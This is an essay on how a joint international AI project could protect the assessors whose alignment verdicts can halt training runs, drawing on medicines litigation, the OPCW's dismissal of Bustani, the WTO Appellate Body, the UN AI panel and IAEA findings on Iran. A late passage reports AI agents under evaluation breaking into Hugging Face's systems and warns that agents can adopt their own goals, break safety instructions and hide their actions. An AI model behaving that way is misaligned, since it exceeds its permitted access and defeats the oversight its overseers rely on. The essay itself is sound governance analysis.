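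The case of Aplidin, a drug for a blood cancer, shows how hard it is to decide who has a conflict of interest. The General Court annulled the refusal to authorise the drug in 2020 because experts involved in the assessment worked for a university hospital. It classed the hospital as a pharmaceutical company because the hospital controlled a cell therapy centre that met the definition of one. Germany and Estonia appealed. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) disagreed with the General Court, holding that controlling such a centre doesn't by itself make a hospital a pharmaceutical company.

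Strict rules on impartiality would have helped with BSE, but they also let a government or laboratory attack a negative alignment verdict without addressing its substance. Many people who can evaluate frontier AI have worked for the companies that build it, own shares in them or hope to work for them later. If one undisclosed link could void a verdict, a laboratory might even gain by keeping quiet about an evaluator's conflict of interest until the verdict turned out to be negative.

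A reasonable safeguard would be a short deadline for objections. The technical body would publish its experts' interests before testing begins, and anyone who knew of a conflict would have to raise it then. If a serious conflict came to light later, the court could order a new assessment by other people, but the scale-up would stay on hold until they finished, because annulling a negative verdict should never count as permission.

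### Who can go to court

Manufacturers brought all the medicines lawsuits described so far, largely because of the rules on standing, which determine who may sue. A company can challenge a decision addressed to it, such as a refusal. Anyone else usually has to show that the decision concerns them directly and individually. Since a 1963 case about imported clementines, the courts have read "individually" to mean that the decision affects them because of something that distinguishes them from everyone else. Alpharma met the test because it had a pending application that gave it procedural rights.

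People endangered by an approval often can't meet the test for standing. The General Court turned away a patient association in case T-278/25. A commercial rival may find the test easier to meet. After Orphacol reached the market, CTRS was able to challenge the approval of a competing cholic acid product because it had a market to protect. Brick Court Chambers' *Landmark judgment on orphan market exclusivity and off-label prescribing* (2015) reports that CTRS won. The competing product's official documents could have encouraged doctors to prescribe it for Orphacol's uses, which would have undermined CTRS's exclusive rights.

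The rule on standing would have a perverse effect if applied to AI. A laboratory that was refused permission to train a system could sue at once. But if governments overrode a negative verdict, the danger would fall on everyone, so hardly anyone could claim to be affected more than others, as the rule requires. Judges would therefore hear far more arguments that the technical body had been too cautious than that governments had been too reckless.

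EU environmental law offers a partial remedy. An environmental association can ask the Commission to review its own decision and can sue if the Commission refuses, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. PAN Europe used this route against the insecticide cypermethrin. It made its request in January 2022 and won almost four years later, when the court annulled the Commission's rejection of the request. The European Commission (2026) then conceded that the request was justified on the four points that the court had upheld. PAN Europe complained in *European Commission delays ban on cypermethrin despite EU Court judgement* that the insecticide was still legal.

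Member states don't have to show that they are individually affected, so an outvoted government is the obvious party to challenge an override in a joint AI project. Governments have taken sides in such disputes, as when the Czech Republic, France and the United Kingdom supported CTRS in its first case. But a smaller member that depends on the leading state for access to the project's models might keep quiet, much as members of the World Heritage Committee avoid antagonising one another.

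The treaty should therefore name at least one other party with a right to sue. The technical body knows the evidence best, but suing the governments that fund it would be risky and might make its next finding look partisan. A separate public advocate would avoid some of these problems, but would need full access to the file, a secure budget, and a duty either to challenge each override or to publish reasons for letting it stand.

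Timing matters as much as standing. The court gave CTRS's second case priority and still took almost a year, long enough for a laboratory to finish a training run and copy the result. A lawsuit in the EU doesn't normally suspend the decision it challenges, but judges can order a suspension quickly, as happened with Ocaliva, a drug for a chronic liver disease. The Commission revoked the drug's authorisation on 30 August 2024, after the committee concluded that its benefits no longer outweighed its risks. The manufacturer asked for an emergency order, and the president of the General Court suspended the revocation within a week. The drug stayed on the market until late November, when the president lifted the suspension.

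That order kept in use a product that the experts wanted withdrawn. A court for a joint AI project should have the opposite power. Filing a challenge to an override would automatically stop the scale-up, and the court could not issue an emergency order allowing one to begin. The court would have to rule within a fixed period, perhaps a few weeks, to keep members from suing merely to slow the others down.

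A court that acts in time makes overriding less attractive, even if it sometimes rules wrongly. In the payoff model, the state that distrusts the verdict gains about 5 by overriding it. If there is an 80% chance that the court stops the run before it starts, leaving the state where it would have been had it waited, the expected gain falls to 1. A penalty of a little over 1, such as the embarrassment of publishing weak reasons, is then enough to deter the state. For leaders who count only a tenth of the loss, the necessary penalty falls from about 27 to a little over 5. If the court rules after the run is over, it barely reduces the penalty needed in either case.

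This assumes that the losing side obeys. The Commission obeyed in Orphacol, but it belongs to a legal order whose member states have accepted the court's authority for decades. A joint AI project would have to establish that authority over a handful of governments, one of them much stronger than the rest. When Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in the 1980s, the United States withdrew from the proceedings, lost, and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. A project's court would be more effective if it could give orders directly to the people who run the data centres, and if the other members held something the leading state needed for training, such as some of the chips or the keys to the stored model.

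## Appointing, paying and removing the people who make the finding

If a court can stop an override, a government has more reason to put pressure on the people who write the findings. It can block their appointment, refuse to renew their terms, cut their budget or dismiss them, all without leaving an overridden finding for a judge to examine. The best-documented dismissal happened in 2002 at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that states comply with the treaty banning those weapons.

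### The dismissal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his term ended, the member states renewed it by acclamation, which should have kept him in office until May 2005. In February 2002 the American representative asked him to resign, and he refused.

On 21 March the United States put a motion of no confidence in Bustani to the Executive Council, a group of 41 member states, but the motion failed. The United States then asked for a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a vote. On 22 April the Conference dismissed him with immediate effect.

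Stanič (2004) points out in *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232* that the two bodies count votes differently. The Council needs two-thirds of all its members, so an abstention works like a vote against. The Conference needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, so an abstention has no effect.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Result | Result under the other body's rule |
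|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Council, 21 March | 17 | 5 | 18 | Motion failed | Passes with 77% |
| Conference, 22 April | 48 | 7 | 43 | Bustani dismissed | Fails with at most 49% |

Some states might have voted differently under a different rule, since abstaining let them avoid offending anyone. But the United States did much better in the body where abstentions didn't count. A joint AI project that wants to make its assessors hard to remove should require two-thirds of all members to vote for removal, and not let a government take a failed motion to another body with an easier rule.

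The United States said that Bustani had managed the organisation's money badly, abandoned transparency and destroyed staff morale. It also objected to his confrontational conduct and his "advocacy of inappropriate roles" for the organisation. The latter objection was about policy as much as management. The OPCW later argued that some members had already had doubts in 2000 and renewed him only because there was no other candidate. Bustani replied that a year would have been plenty of time to find one, since finding his replacement took two months.

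Bustani and his supporters give a different motive. He had been trying to persuade Iraq to join the treaty, which would have given his inspectors access to its suspected chemical weapons and might have weakened the American case for the war that began in March 2003. He also told the tribunal that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. Years later he alleged that John Bolton, the American official who led the campaign against him, had given him 24 hours to leave and mentioned that his sons lived in New York.

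Both motives could have played a part, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each mattered. No finding was in dispute, because Iraq hadn't joined the treaty. If Bustani is right, the United States removed him to prevent a finding his inspectors might have made later. This kind of pressure is very hard to prove, because there is no early draft to compare with a softened final version.

### What the tribunal decided

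Bustani complained to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international organisations. In the Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, the judges first had to decide whether they could hear the case at all. The OPCW gave four reasons why they couldn't:

- It argued that a director-general is not a staff member, because its rules describe staff as subject to the director-general's authority. The judges replied that the chemical weapons treaty forbids the director-general, the inspectors and the other staff alike to take instructions from governments. Bustani was therefore an international civil servant with the same right to complain.
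- It pointed out that his contract did not mention the tribunal, whereas UNESCO had added such a clause to its own director-general's contract in 1999. The judges thought that UNESCO's clause was a useful clarification, but that its absence elsewhere did not exclude them.
- It described the dismissal as a political decision by its highest body. The judges held that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision even if the reasons are political.
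- It objected that he had not first used the internal appeals procedure. But that would have meant going to an appeals council set up under his own authority, with his successor making the final decision. The judges let him come to them directly.

On the merits, the judges found that the special session was properly convened and that the Conference had broad powers. But they called the reasons for the dismissal "extremely vague", since the decision mentioned only a lack of confidence. They also said that a fixed term helps protect the independence of an organisation's head. If the states that appointed an official could end the term whenever they liked, officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change".

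The tribunal allowed for dismissal in exceptional cases of grave misconduct, provided the official could mount an effective defence before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had answered the charges against him, but only before the member states that were deciding whether to dismiss him. Because the judges could annul the dismissal on these grounds, they did not decide whether he had managed the organisation badly or whether Iraq was the real reason.

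They awarded him the pay he would have received until May 2005, minus what the OPCW had already paid him when he left, plus €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million in moral damages, which he intended to give to the organisation's aid programme for developing countries. He later donated the €50,000.

The judgment came almost fifteen months after the dismissal. Bustani had not asked for his job back, and his successor had been in office for nearly a year. The OPCW paid the compensation from its own budget, so the United States paid only a share. In the payoff model, that share adds almost nothing to a state's penalty for removing an inconvenient official. A project's tribunal should therefore be able to keep an official in office while it hears the case, and should have to rule within weeks.

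International lawyers have questioned whether a tribunal for staff disputes should review such decisions. Jan Klabbers asked in the title of a 2004 article whether the case was "constitutionalism in disguise". A tribunal that usually deals with pay and promotion had annulled a decision of an organisation's highest political body, and the member states had never clearly given it that power. A practical objection is that the head of an international organisation has to negotiate with governments, and can't do that well after losing the confidence of most of them. National governments replace ministers and ambassadors for this reason without accusing them of misconduct.

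This objection has some force when the official is partly a diplomat. It is much weaker when the official interprets test results, since a government may lose confidence in an assessor simply because it dislikes the results. A joint AI project could therefore separate the two jobs. Two-thirds of all members could dismiss the chief administrator for any reason, while only an independent tribunal could remove the assessors. The assessors' findings and pay would then need to be outside the administrator's control.

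### Blocked appointments

Protection against dismissal does not help if governments leave the posts empty. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body used to have seven members, who heard appeals in trade disputes. Each could serve up to two four-year terms. Governments appointed them by consensus, so any one government could block a candidate.

In 2016 the United States refused to renew the term of Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, and criticised his part in particular decisions. From 2017 it blocked every new appointment. An appeal needs three members, but by mid-December 2019 only one remained. That member's term ended in November 2020, and the Appellate Body has been empty since.

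The United States complained that the Appellate Body missed its deadlines, treated its earlier rulings as binding precedents and invented obligations governments had never agreed to. Administrations of both parties made these complaints, and some other countries shared a few. But the consensus rule let one government shut down the Appellate Body for everyone. A government that loses a case can now stop the ruling from taking effect by lodging an appeal that nobody will hear.

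The rule for what happens without a valid finding determines which governments benefit from empty seats in a joint AI project. A government that wants to hold the others back can block appointments if the project must stop, while one that wants to scale up can block them if the project may continue. Letting members serve until they are replaced avoids an empty body, but it gives governments that like the current members a reason to block their successors.

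A better solution is to have someone else fill the seat after a deadline. The World Trade Organization does this for the panels that first hear a dispute. If the two sides can't agree on the panellists within 20 days, either can ask the organisation's director-general to choose them. These panels have kept working even though the Appellate Body has stopped.

### Renewal and mass dismissal

A government that dislikes an expert may only need to wait and back another candidate. In April 2002, the month the OPCW dismissed Bustani, Robert Watson lost the chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change after the United States backed someone else. Stanič describes Watson as a prominent critic of the United States who wanted urgent action on global warming. Nobody dismissed Watson, so he had no dismissal to challenge before a tribunal.

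The usual remedy is a single non-renewable term. Its length is a compromise, because assessors on a very short term will soon be looking for another job, and the knowledge of AI they bring to a very long one may go out of date.

Governments can also stagger the assessors' terms. Suppose a technical body has nine assessors with six-year terms, and three of them leave every two years. Even a government that controlled every new appointment would have only three of the nine seats after one round and six after two. It would wait two to four years for a majority, depending on when it started, which is a long time for a government worried about a rival only months behind.

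Staggered terms protect a body only if nobody can dismiss all its members at once. In June 2025 the American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends who should receive which vaccines. Kennedy accused the committee of persistent conflicts of interest and said that a clean sweep was necessary to restore public trust. Staggered terms are meant to delay a new administration in appointing a majority, and he pointed out that this one would have had to wait until 2028 without the removals.

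Kennedy named eight replacements two days later. In December 2025 the new committee voted 8 to 3 to end the longstanding recommendation that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine. To make this change under the old committee, the government would probably have had to override its experts openly. After the dismissals it could follow its committee's advice, so counting overrides would not have revealed any pressure.

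The democratic argument for allowing such dismissals is that experts whose work affects millions of people should answer to someone, and voters can remove the politicians who appoint them. The US Supreme Court relied partly on this kind of accountability in June 2025, when it upheld the structure of another panel that recommends preventive care. It noted that the health secretary can dismiss that panel's members at will and review their recommendations.

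Governments in a joint AI project would remain accountable by making the decision, so they do not also need control over the findings. The treaty could list a few grounds for removing an assessor, such as incapacity, grave misconduct or deliberately hiding a conflict of interest. The accusers would have to prove their case against each assessor separately, and the assessor's earlier findings would stand unless the tribunal ordered a new assessment.

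### The next job

Officials with secure terms may still want to please whoever can give them their next post. Rafael Grossi ran for UN Secretary-General in 2026 while still leading the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. To win, a candidate needs at least nine votes in the 15-member Security Council and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States (Farge and Brunnstrom, 2026, *Ecuador's Espinosa quits UN chief race as Nusseibeh gains ground*). All five governments have nuclear weapons and strong views about other countries' nuclear programmes.

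Grossi received nine favourable votes in the seventh informal poll, at the end of October, according to Skai.gr's *Εκλογή ΓΓ ΟΗΕ* (2026). In the tenth poll, a month later, he was not among the top three. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led, and Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates and Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett of Guyana tied for second, according to Enikos' *ΟΗΕ* (2026). But two permanent members opposed Grynspan, and at the start of December the Council had not chosen anyone.

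None of this shows that Grossi's ambition changed any nuclear finding. But a government accused of breaking the rules can now claim that his ambition did, and the claim would be hard to disprove. His weaker result in the later poll doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because he would have had the same incentive whether or not he won.

Rules against this kind of conflict tend to be weak. In 1946 the UN General Assembly called it "desirable" that no government offer a retiring Secretary-General a post straight away, partly because someone leaving that job would know many governments' secrets. For the 2026 race, the Assembly suggested that candidates who held UN posts consider suspending their work while they campaigned.

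A joint AI project could go further and forbid its assessors to seek another international office while they serve. It could also bar them from working for a member government or an AI laboratory for a few years afterwards. This second restriction would make recruitment harder, because many of the best candidates will come from laboratories and expect to return. The project could pay them during the waiting period, which would cost a lot per person but probably little compared with a large training run.

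### Who pays

Governments fund international bodies mainly through *assessed contributions*, which members have a legal duty to pay, and *voluntary contributions*, which they can offer or withdraw. Assessed contributions are usually safer, but a large contributor can still refuse to pay them, as Bustani said the United States had threatened to do.

Penalties for not paying are often slow to take effect. A country loses its vote in the UN General Assembly only when it owes at least two full years of contributions. A powerful state may not worry much about losing its vote, and a technical body could run out of money long before that happened.

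Some regulators charge the companies they regulate. The European Medicines Agency gets most of its income from fees, so it depends less on governments but more on a steady flow of applications. A joint AI project could similarly give its technical body a percentage of the training budget. But if the percentage applied only to runs that went ahead, every negative alignment verdict would reduce the assessors' income. A fixed sum, paid several years in advance into an account that no single government controls, would avoid this. The sum should also cover computing power, since assessors who have to ask the engineers for it can't easily run tests that the engineers dislike.

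### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The United Nations has recently made many of these choices for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 members write an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects outside the military, as well as shorter briefs, but they have no regulatory role.

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General recommends a list of candidates after an open competition, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

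The Assembly approved the 40 names as a single list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the American delegate's complaint that the panel was a "significant overreach" of the UN's role. The Inquirer reported that the United States also objected to "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. The published criteria, which include expertise, a range of disciplines, and a balance of regions and sexes, are broad and leave a lot of room for judgement about who gets in.

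Under the World Trade Organization's consensus rule, the United States could have blocked the whole panel. Majority voting prevented this, and voting on a single list kept governments from rejecting individual scientists. But the single list also made it hard to oppose one doubtful candidate. Ukraine supported the panel but had serious reservations about the expert Russia had nominated, whom it linked to a state-owned bank, and it abstained on the entire list. The United Nations' *Panel Members* describes Andrei Neznamov, the only member from Russia, as a managing director at Sberbank.

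A joint project could keep the single list and let an independent committee examine each candidate's conflicts of interest before the vote.

The Council on Foreign Relations explains that when governments negotiated the panel's rules, developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts, as well as the channel for guidance that richer countries opposed. The final text only requires "due consideration" for governments' nominations. Governments were also wary of the UN itself. They did not want its digital technology office to have the job of supporting the panel, and asked for support from across the UN system instead. In practice, the head of that office coordinates the panel's secretariat, although the UN says that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work and that nobody at the UN has to approve the findings.

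All 40 panel members serve three-year terms that end on 11 February 2029. The founding resolution has no rules on renewing or removing members. If governments dislike the panel's work, they can replace everyone in 2029. They may be able to act sooner, because the General Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel's mandate during a review planned for 2027. Members who want the panel to survive therefore have a reason to avoid angering too many governments in its first two years.

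The seats are also unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. Members can't easily bring a case like Bustani's, since they have neither a salary nor an ordinary employment contract. They also have to earn a living elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations counts four whose main jobs are at large American technology companies, apparently Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. No member's official biography mentions a current post at OpenAI or Anthropic.

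Banning everyone with an industry job would exclude people who know how companies build these systems. The UN instead requires members of its Scientific Panel on AI to declare financial, professional and personal interests when they apply and throughout their terms. But in July 2026 Tucker, Dignum and colleagues complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's report contained no individual declarations. The report named the panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without saying how much each had given or on what conditions. By contrast, the European Medicines Agency lets anyone search its experts' declarations.

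Tucker and colleagues stress that this isn't evidence of capture. They want the panel to publish full declarations and set up a permanent committee that can exclude members from work where they have a conflict of interest. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that nobody can connect a government's money with a particular report. One of these critics, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory group that recommended creating the panel.

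They were also concerned about disagreements inside the panel. The preliminary report presents a broad consensus and notes only that no member endorses every point. In February, Britain had asked the members to agree on how to handle differences of opinion and to publish the procedure. Without a published procedure, readers can't tell whether a cautious sentence reflects weak evidence or a compromise with one determined member.

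The panel took on a more sensitive subject in September. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a brief released as world leaders met in New York, the panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of AI agents, especially as they become more capable. It warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) adds that the panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

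This is some evidence that the panel is independent. It chose the topic, named one of the world's most powerful AI companies and criticised how the industry trains its systems. It did so within months of the incident, whereas governments would probably have needed much longer to agree on a text line by line.

Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. The brief was hardly lenient towards OpenAI, although ties to a company's funders might make a panel more lenient towards that company. A bias could also make a panel too harsh. Tucker and colleagues had already noticed that the July report's emphasis on catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some of the panel's best-known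 members, though they did not doubt those members' integrity.

The brief's conclusions may well be correct, whatever its authors' connections. But the panel's position would have been stronger if it had published every member's interests before assessing OpenAI. Readers could then have judged the ties for themselves, and a company or government that disliked the brief would have had to argue more about the evidence.

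So far the panel has had little power over governments or companies, since none of them has to act on its reports. The technical body of a joint AI project could delay a training run worth billions of dollars, so it would face far more pressure. Unpaid members with jobs at the laboratories would be a much greater risk there, and the project would probably need full-time assessors with good salaries and staggered terms.

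## Carrying a finding from inspectors to governments: nuclear and chemical weapons

Secure jobs and steady funding help assessors write an honest finding, but the finding still has to reach governments that can act on it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has an unusually explicit procedure for this. Its inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons use their uranium and plutonium only for peaceful purposes. They report an adverse finding to the agency's head, who passes it to a board of governments, which sometimes refers it to the UN Security Council. The finding can be softened, delayed or dropped at every stage.

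### Where the inspectors' job ends

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors "shall report any non-compliance to the Director General", who passes the report to the 35-state Board of Governors. The Board calls on the country to remedy any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred" and "shall report the non-compliance to all members and to the Security Council". The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but each of its five permanent members, which include Russia and China, can veto its resolutions.

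Despite the repeated "shall", the process is not automatic, because the Board first has to find that non-compliance occurred. The standard safeguards agreement that countries sign with the agency, known as INFCIRC/153, gives the Board more discretion. Under paragraph 19, in the text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the Board "may make the reports" described in the Statute when the agency finds it is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of uranium or plutonium to weapons.

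This is close to a negative alignment verdict. Inspectors don't have to show that a country is building a bomb, just as an AI project's technical body wouldn't have to show that a system would escape. Carlson (2022) explains in *IAEA safeguards* that the negotiators chose this wording because they doubted that the agency could ever prove diversion. Carlson reads "may" as allowing the Board to act on strong suspicion, but not to keep quiet once it has found non-compliance. Carlson also thinks that refusing to cooperate can be enough for an adverse finding. Otherwise, a country could avoid one by shutting the inspectors out.

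Only a small part of the process is purely technical. The agreement defines the technical conclusion as the amount of material unaccounted for in each area over a given period, with the limits of accuracy. An inspector might report that five kilograms of uranium are unaccounted for, give or take two. Deciding whether this is poor bookkeeping or part of a weapons programme takes more judgement, and the Board decides whether to accuse the government. The member states have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance. A country can take most disputes about its agreement to arbitration, but not a finding under paragraph 19, so no court reviews the Board's reasons as EU judges review the Commission's.

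### One word in the 2003 report on Iran

In 2002 Iran faced allegations that it was building undeclared nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016) describes how governments then pressed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) over its choice of words. The United States wanted the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, to write "non-compliance" because it expected the word to send the case to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and preferred to avoid such a finding for the time being.

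ElBaradei asked the agency's lawyers, who advised that he could decide whether and when to report non-compliance and which term to use. His report of 10 November 2003 referred to Iran's "breaches of its obligation to comply". In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the agency's safeguards department, says there is no real difference between this phrase and "non-compliance".

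Iran later claimed that its referral to the Security Council had no legal basis because the inspectors had never concluded that it was in non-compliance. Goldschmidt thinks this argument is wrong, and it does seem weak, but it would have been harder to make if the inspectors had used the word "non-compliance" instead of a softer phrase.

The Board also waited almost 27 months after ElBaradei's report to refer Iran to the Security Council. In October 2003 Iran had promised the British, French and German foreign ministers that it would accept stricter inspections and suspend enrichment, the process that makes uranium usable in reactors or bombs. The Board found Iran in non-compliance only in September 2005 and referred it in February 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when Iran didn't comply.

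Delay was defensible because Iran suspended much of its enrichment work during the talks. But governments could have let the agency use the word "non-compliance" and postponed only the consequences, as they did in 2005. A joint AI project could require its technical body to choose from a few fixed verdicts and let governments decide how quickly to respond, as long as the scale-up stays on hold in the meantime.

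### A gentler response to South Korea

The Board treated South Korea quite differently. In 2004 the South Korean government told the agency that scientists at a state research institute had carried out undeclared experiments. These included enriching uranium and separating plutonium, the two main ways to make material for a bomb. The government said it had neither known about nor authorised them. The Director General called the failure to report the experiments a matter of serious concern.

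In November 2004 the Board declined to adopt a resolution. Its chairman summarised the discussion, welcomed South Korea's cooperation and repeated the concern. Nobody formally declared non-compliance, and the case never went to the Security Council.

There were good reasons to be lenient. South Korea had come forward, the quantities were small, and there was no sign that the experiments had continued. Carlson adds that poor training or weak national oversight can cause a failure to declare material, and that both were evident here. But Goldschmidt thinks the violations were clear, that some early South Korean actions looked like attempts to conceal them, and that politics also strongly influenced the decision. South Korea was taking part in talks about North Korea's weapons, and the Board had not yet declared Iran in non-compliance for much more serious violations. The Board treated Egypt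 similarly a few months later.

The Board could have been both lenient and consistent by treating South Korea as it had treated Libya. Earlier in 2004, it had found Libya in non-compliance over a secret weapons programme that Libya had agreed to give up, and reported the finding to the Security Council "for information purposes only". Libya faced no new sanctions.

Goldschmidt suggests treating every special report on a country as a report of non-compliance unless it explicitly states otherwise. Officials might respond by putting awkward cases in their less detailed annual report, though Goldschmidt thinks they would be unlikely to risk the agency's credibility that way. In an AI project, officials might similarly be tempted to give a friendly country's laboratory a private warning and a rival member's laboratory a formal verdict. The technical body should therefore have to issue a verdict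 on every system above a certain size, whichever country built it.

### From the 2025 finding to the 2026 referral

The Security Council suspended its sanctions under a 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme, but the International Atomic Energy Agency kept investigating uranium traces at undeclared sites. In May 2025 its Director General, Rafael Grossi, who later ran for UN Secretary-General while in office, reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites. The agency concluded that the three sites had been part of an undeclared, structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It could not tell whether the material had been used up, mixed with declared stocks or kept outside safeguards.

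The Board responded on 12 June with a resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Its preamble lists Grossi's conclusions about particles, places and missing explanations. The Board added its own finding that Iran's failures amounted to non-compliance. It also found, under paragraph 19, that the agency could not rule out diversion, but it postponed the report to the Security Council. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reported that China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against the resolution.

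Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites later that month. An operation of that size takes much longer than a day to prepare, so the vote probably didn't cause the attack. But Iranian officials accused the agency of giving the attackers a pretext. A few days into the war, Grossi said in a television interview that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, and Iran's foreign ministry complained that he had said so too late. His statement was consistent with the finding, because failing to rule out diversion isn't the same as detecting a bomb programme, but governments and the public can easily miss the difference. Inspectors who issue a negative alignment verdict should state what they are not claiming as prominently as the verdict itself.

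Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in late June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. They later returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones. In November the agency's Board demanded information about Iran's uranium stockpile, and Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections of the bombed sites would resume (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

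The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a war that was still under way in September. In June the Board demanded a complete account of Iran's nuclear material and access to verify it, in a resolution published as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Before the 2025 strikes the agency had calculated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Grossi has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs. On 7 September he told the Board that the agency had lost track of the stockpile more than a year earlier, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi* reported.

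Two days later the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), an Associated Press story, confirms the referral and the vote.

| Date | What the Board did about Iran | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Found non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Reported it to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
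| 12 June 2025 | Found non-compliance again | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Demanded information on the stockpile | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Demanded a full account and access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported it to the Security Council again | 23 | 3 | 8 |

All six resolutions passed easily because the Board needs only a majority of the states that vote for or against. If the Board had needed two-thirds of all its members, as the chemical weapons organisation's Executive Council does, each resolution would have required 24 votes, and only the 2006 referral would have passed. Requiring two-thirds of all members is sensible for dismissing an official but bad for adopting an adverse finding, because every nervous government that abstained would help the accused state.

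The sponsors of the September resolution described the referral as mandatory. In the statement published by the UK government (2026), they said the Board had repeatedly deferred its duty to report in order to give Iran time to cooperate. The Statute sets no deadline, so the Board took almost fifteen months to make the required referral.

### A veto on enforcement

The referral is unlikely to lead to new sanctions, because Russia and China can veto them. Eight days after the Board's vote, the two countries vetoed a resolution to renew a panel of experts that monitors the existing sanctions on Iran. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted for it. When the Council discussed the referral in October, Russia disputed the legality of the meeting, according to *China slams US policy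 on Iran as Russia rejects legality of nuclear* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster.

Those sanctions were in force only because of an unusual default rule. When the Council endorsed the 2015 deal, it decided that the old sanctions would return 30 days after a party complained of a serious violation, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore block that vote with its veto, but could not use the veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions came back in September, though Russia and China deny that this was lawful.

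A joint AI project could use the same mechanism, so that after a negative alignment verdict a pause continues until governments vote to lift it. But the panel's fate shows a weakness, because the sanctions returned by default while the experts monitoring them needed a new vote to continue. A project should protect the inspectors who check the pause, and their budget, as well as the pause.

### Iran's charge of politicisation

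In June 2026 Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, accused the IAEA of turning a technical report into a "tool of political pressure". According to AFP's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*, he argued that nobody could bomb the sites, destroy the safe access that inspections require, and then hold the result against Iran. In September Iran, Russia and China jointly declared that the referral to the UN Security Council "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

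The agency acknowledged in its June report that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation, but said it still had to verify Iran's nuclear material without delay. Grossi said much the same in September and called for a return to diplomacy.

Iran is partly right. Governments with allies and enemies cast the Board's votes, and one of the September resolution's four sponsors was at war with Iran at the time. The agency has never condemned the strikes on sites it was responsible for inspecting. But Iran's foreign ministry went too far when it claimed that the alleged non-compliance resulted from the attacks, in remarks reported in Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The Board made its original finding the day before the first strikes, and that finding concerned uranium traces the agency had investigated for years.

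The dispute over access is harder to judge. Before the war, Carlson accepted that a major safety problem could justify keeping inspectors out for a limited time. The standard agreement then requires the country and the agency to promptly arrange another way to verify the material. Bomb damage and the threat of further attacks are major safety problems, but they don't explain why Iran has also withheld updated reports on its stockpile.

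### Evidence that governments hold

Iran could end most of the inspections because the International Atomic Energy Agency depends on the countries it inspects for access. The agency's standard agreement also requires a country's consent to each inspector, and in 2023 Iran withdrew its consent for several of the most experienced ones. An AI laboratory that could choose its evaluators might also reject the people most likely to find a problem.

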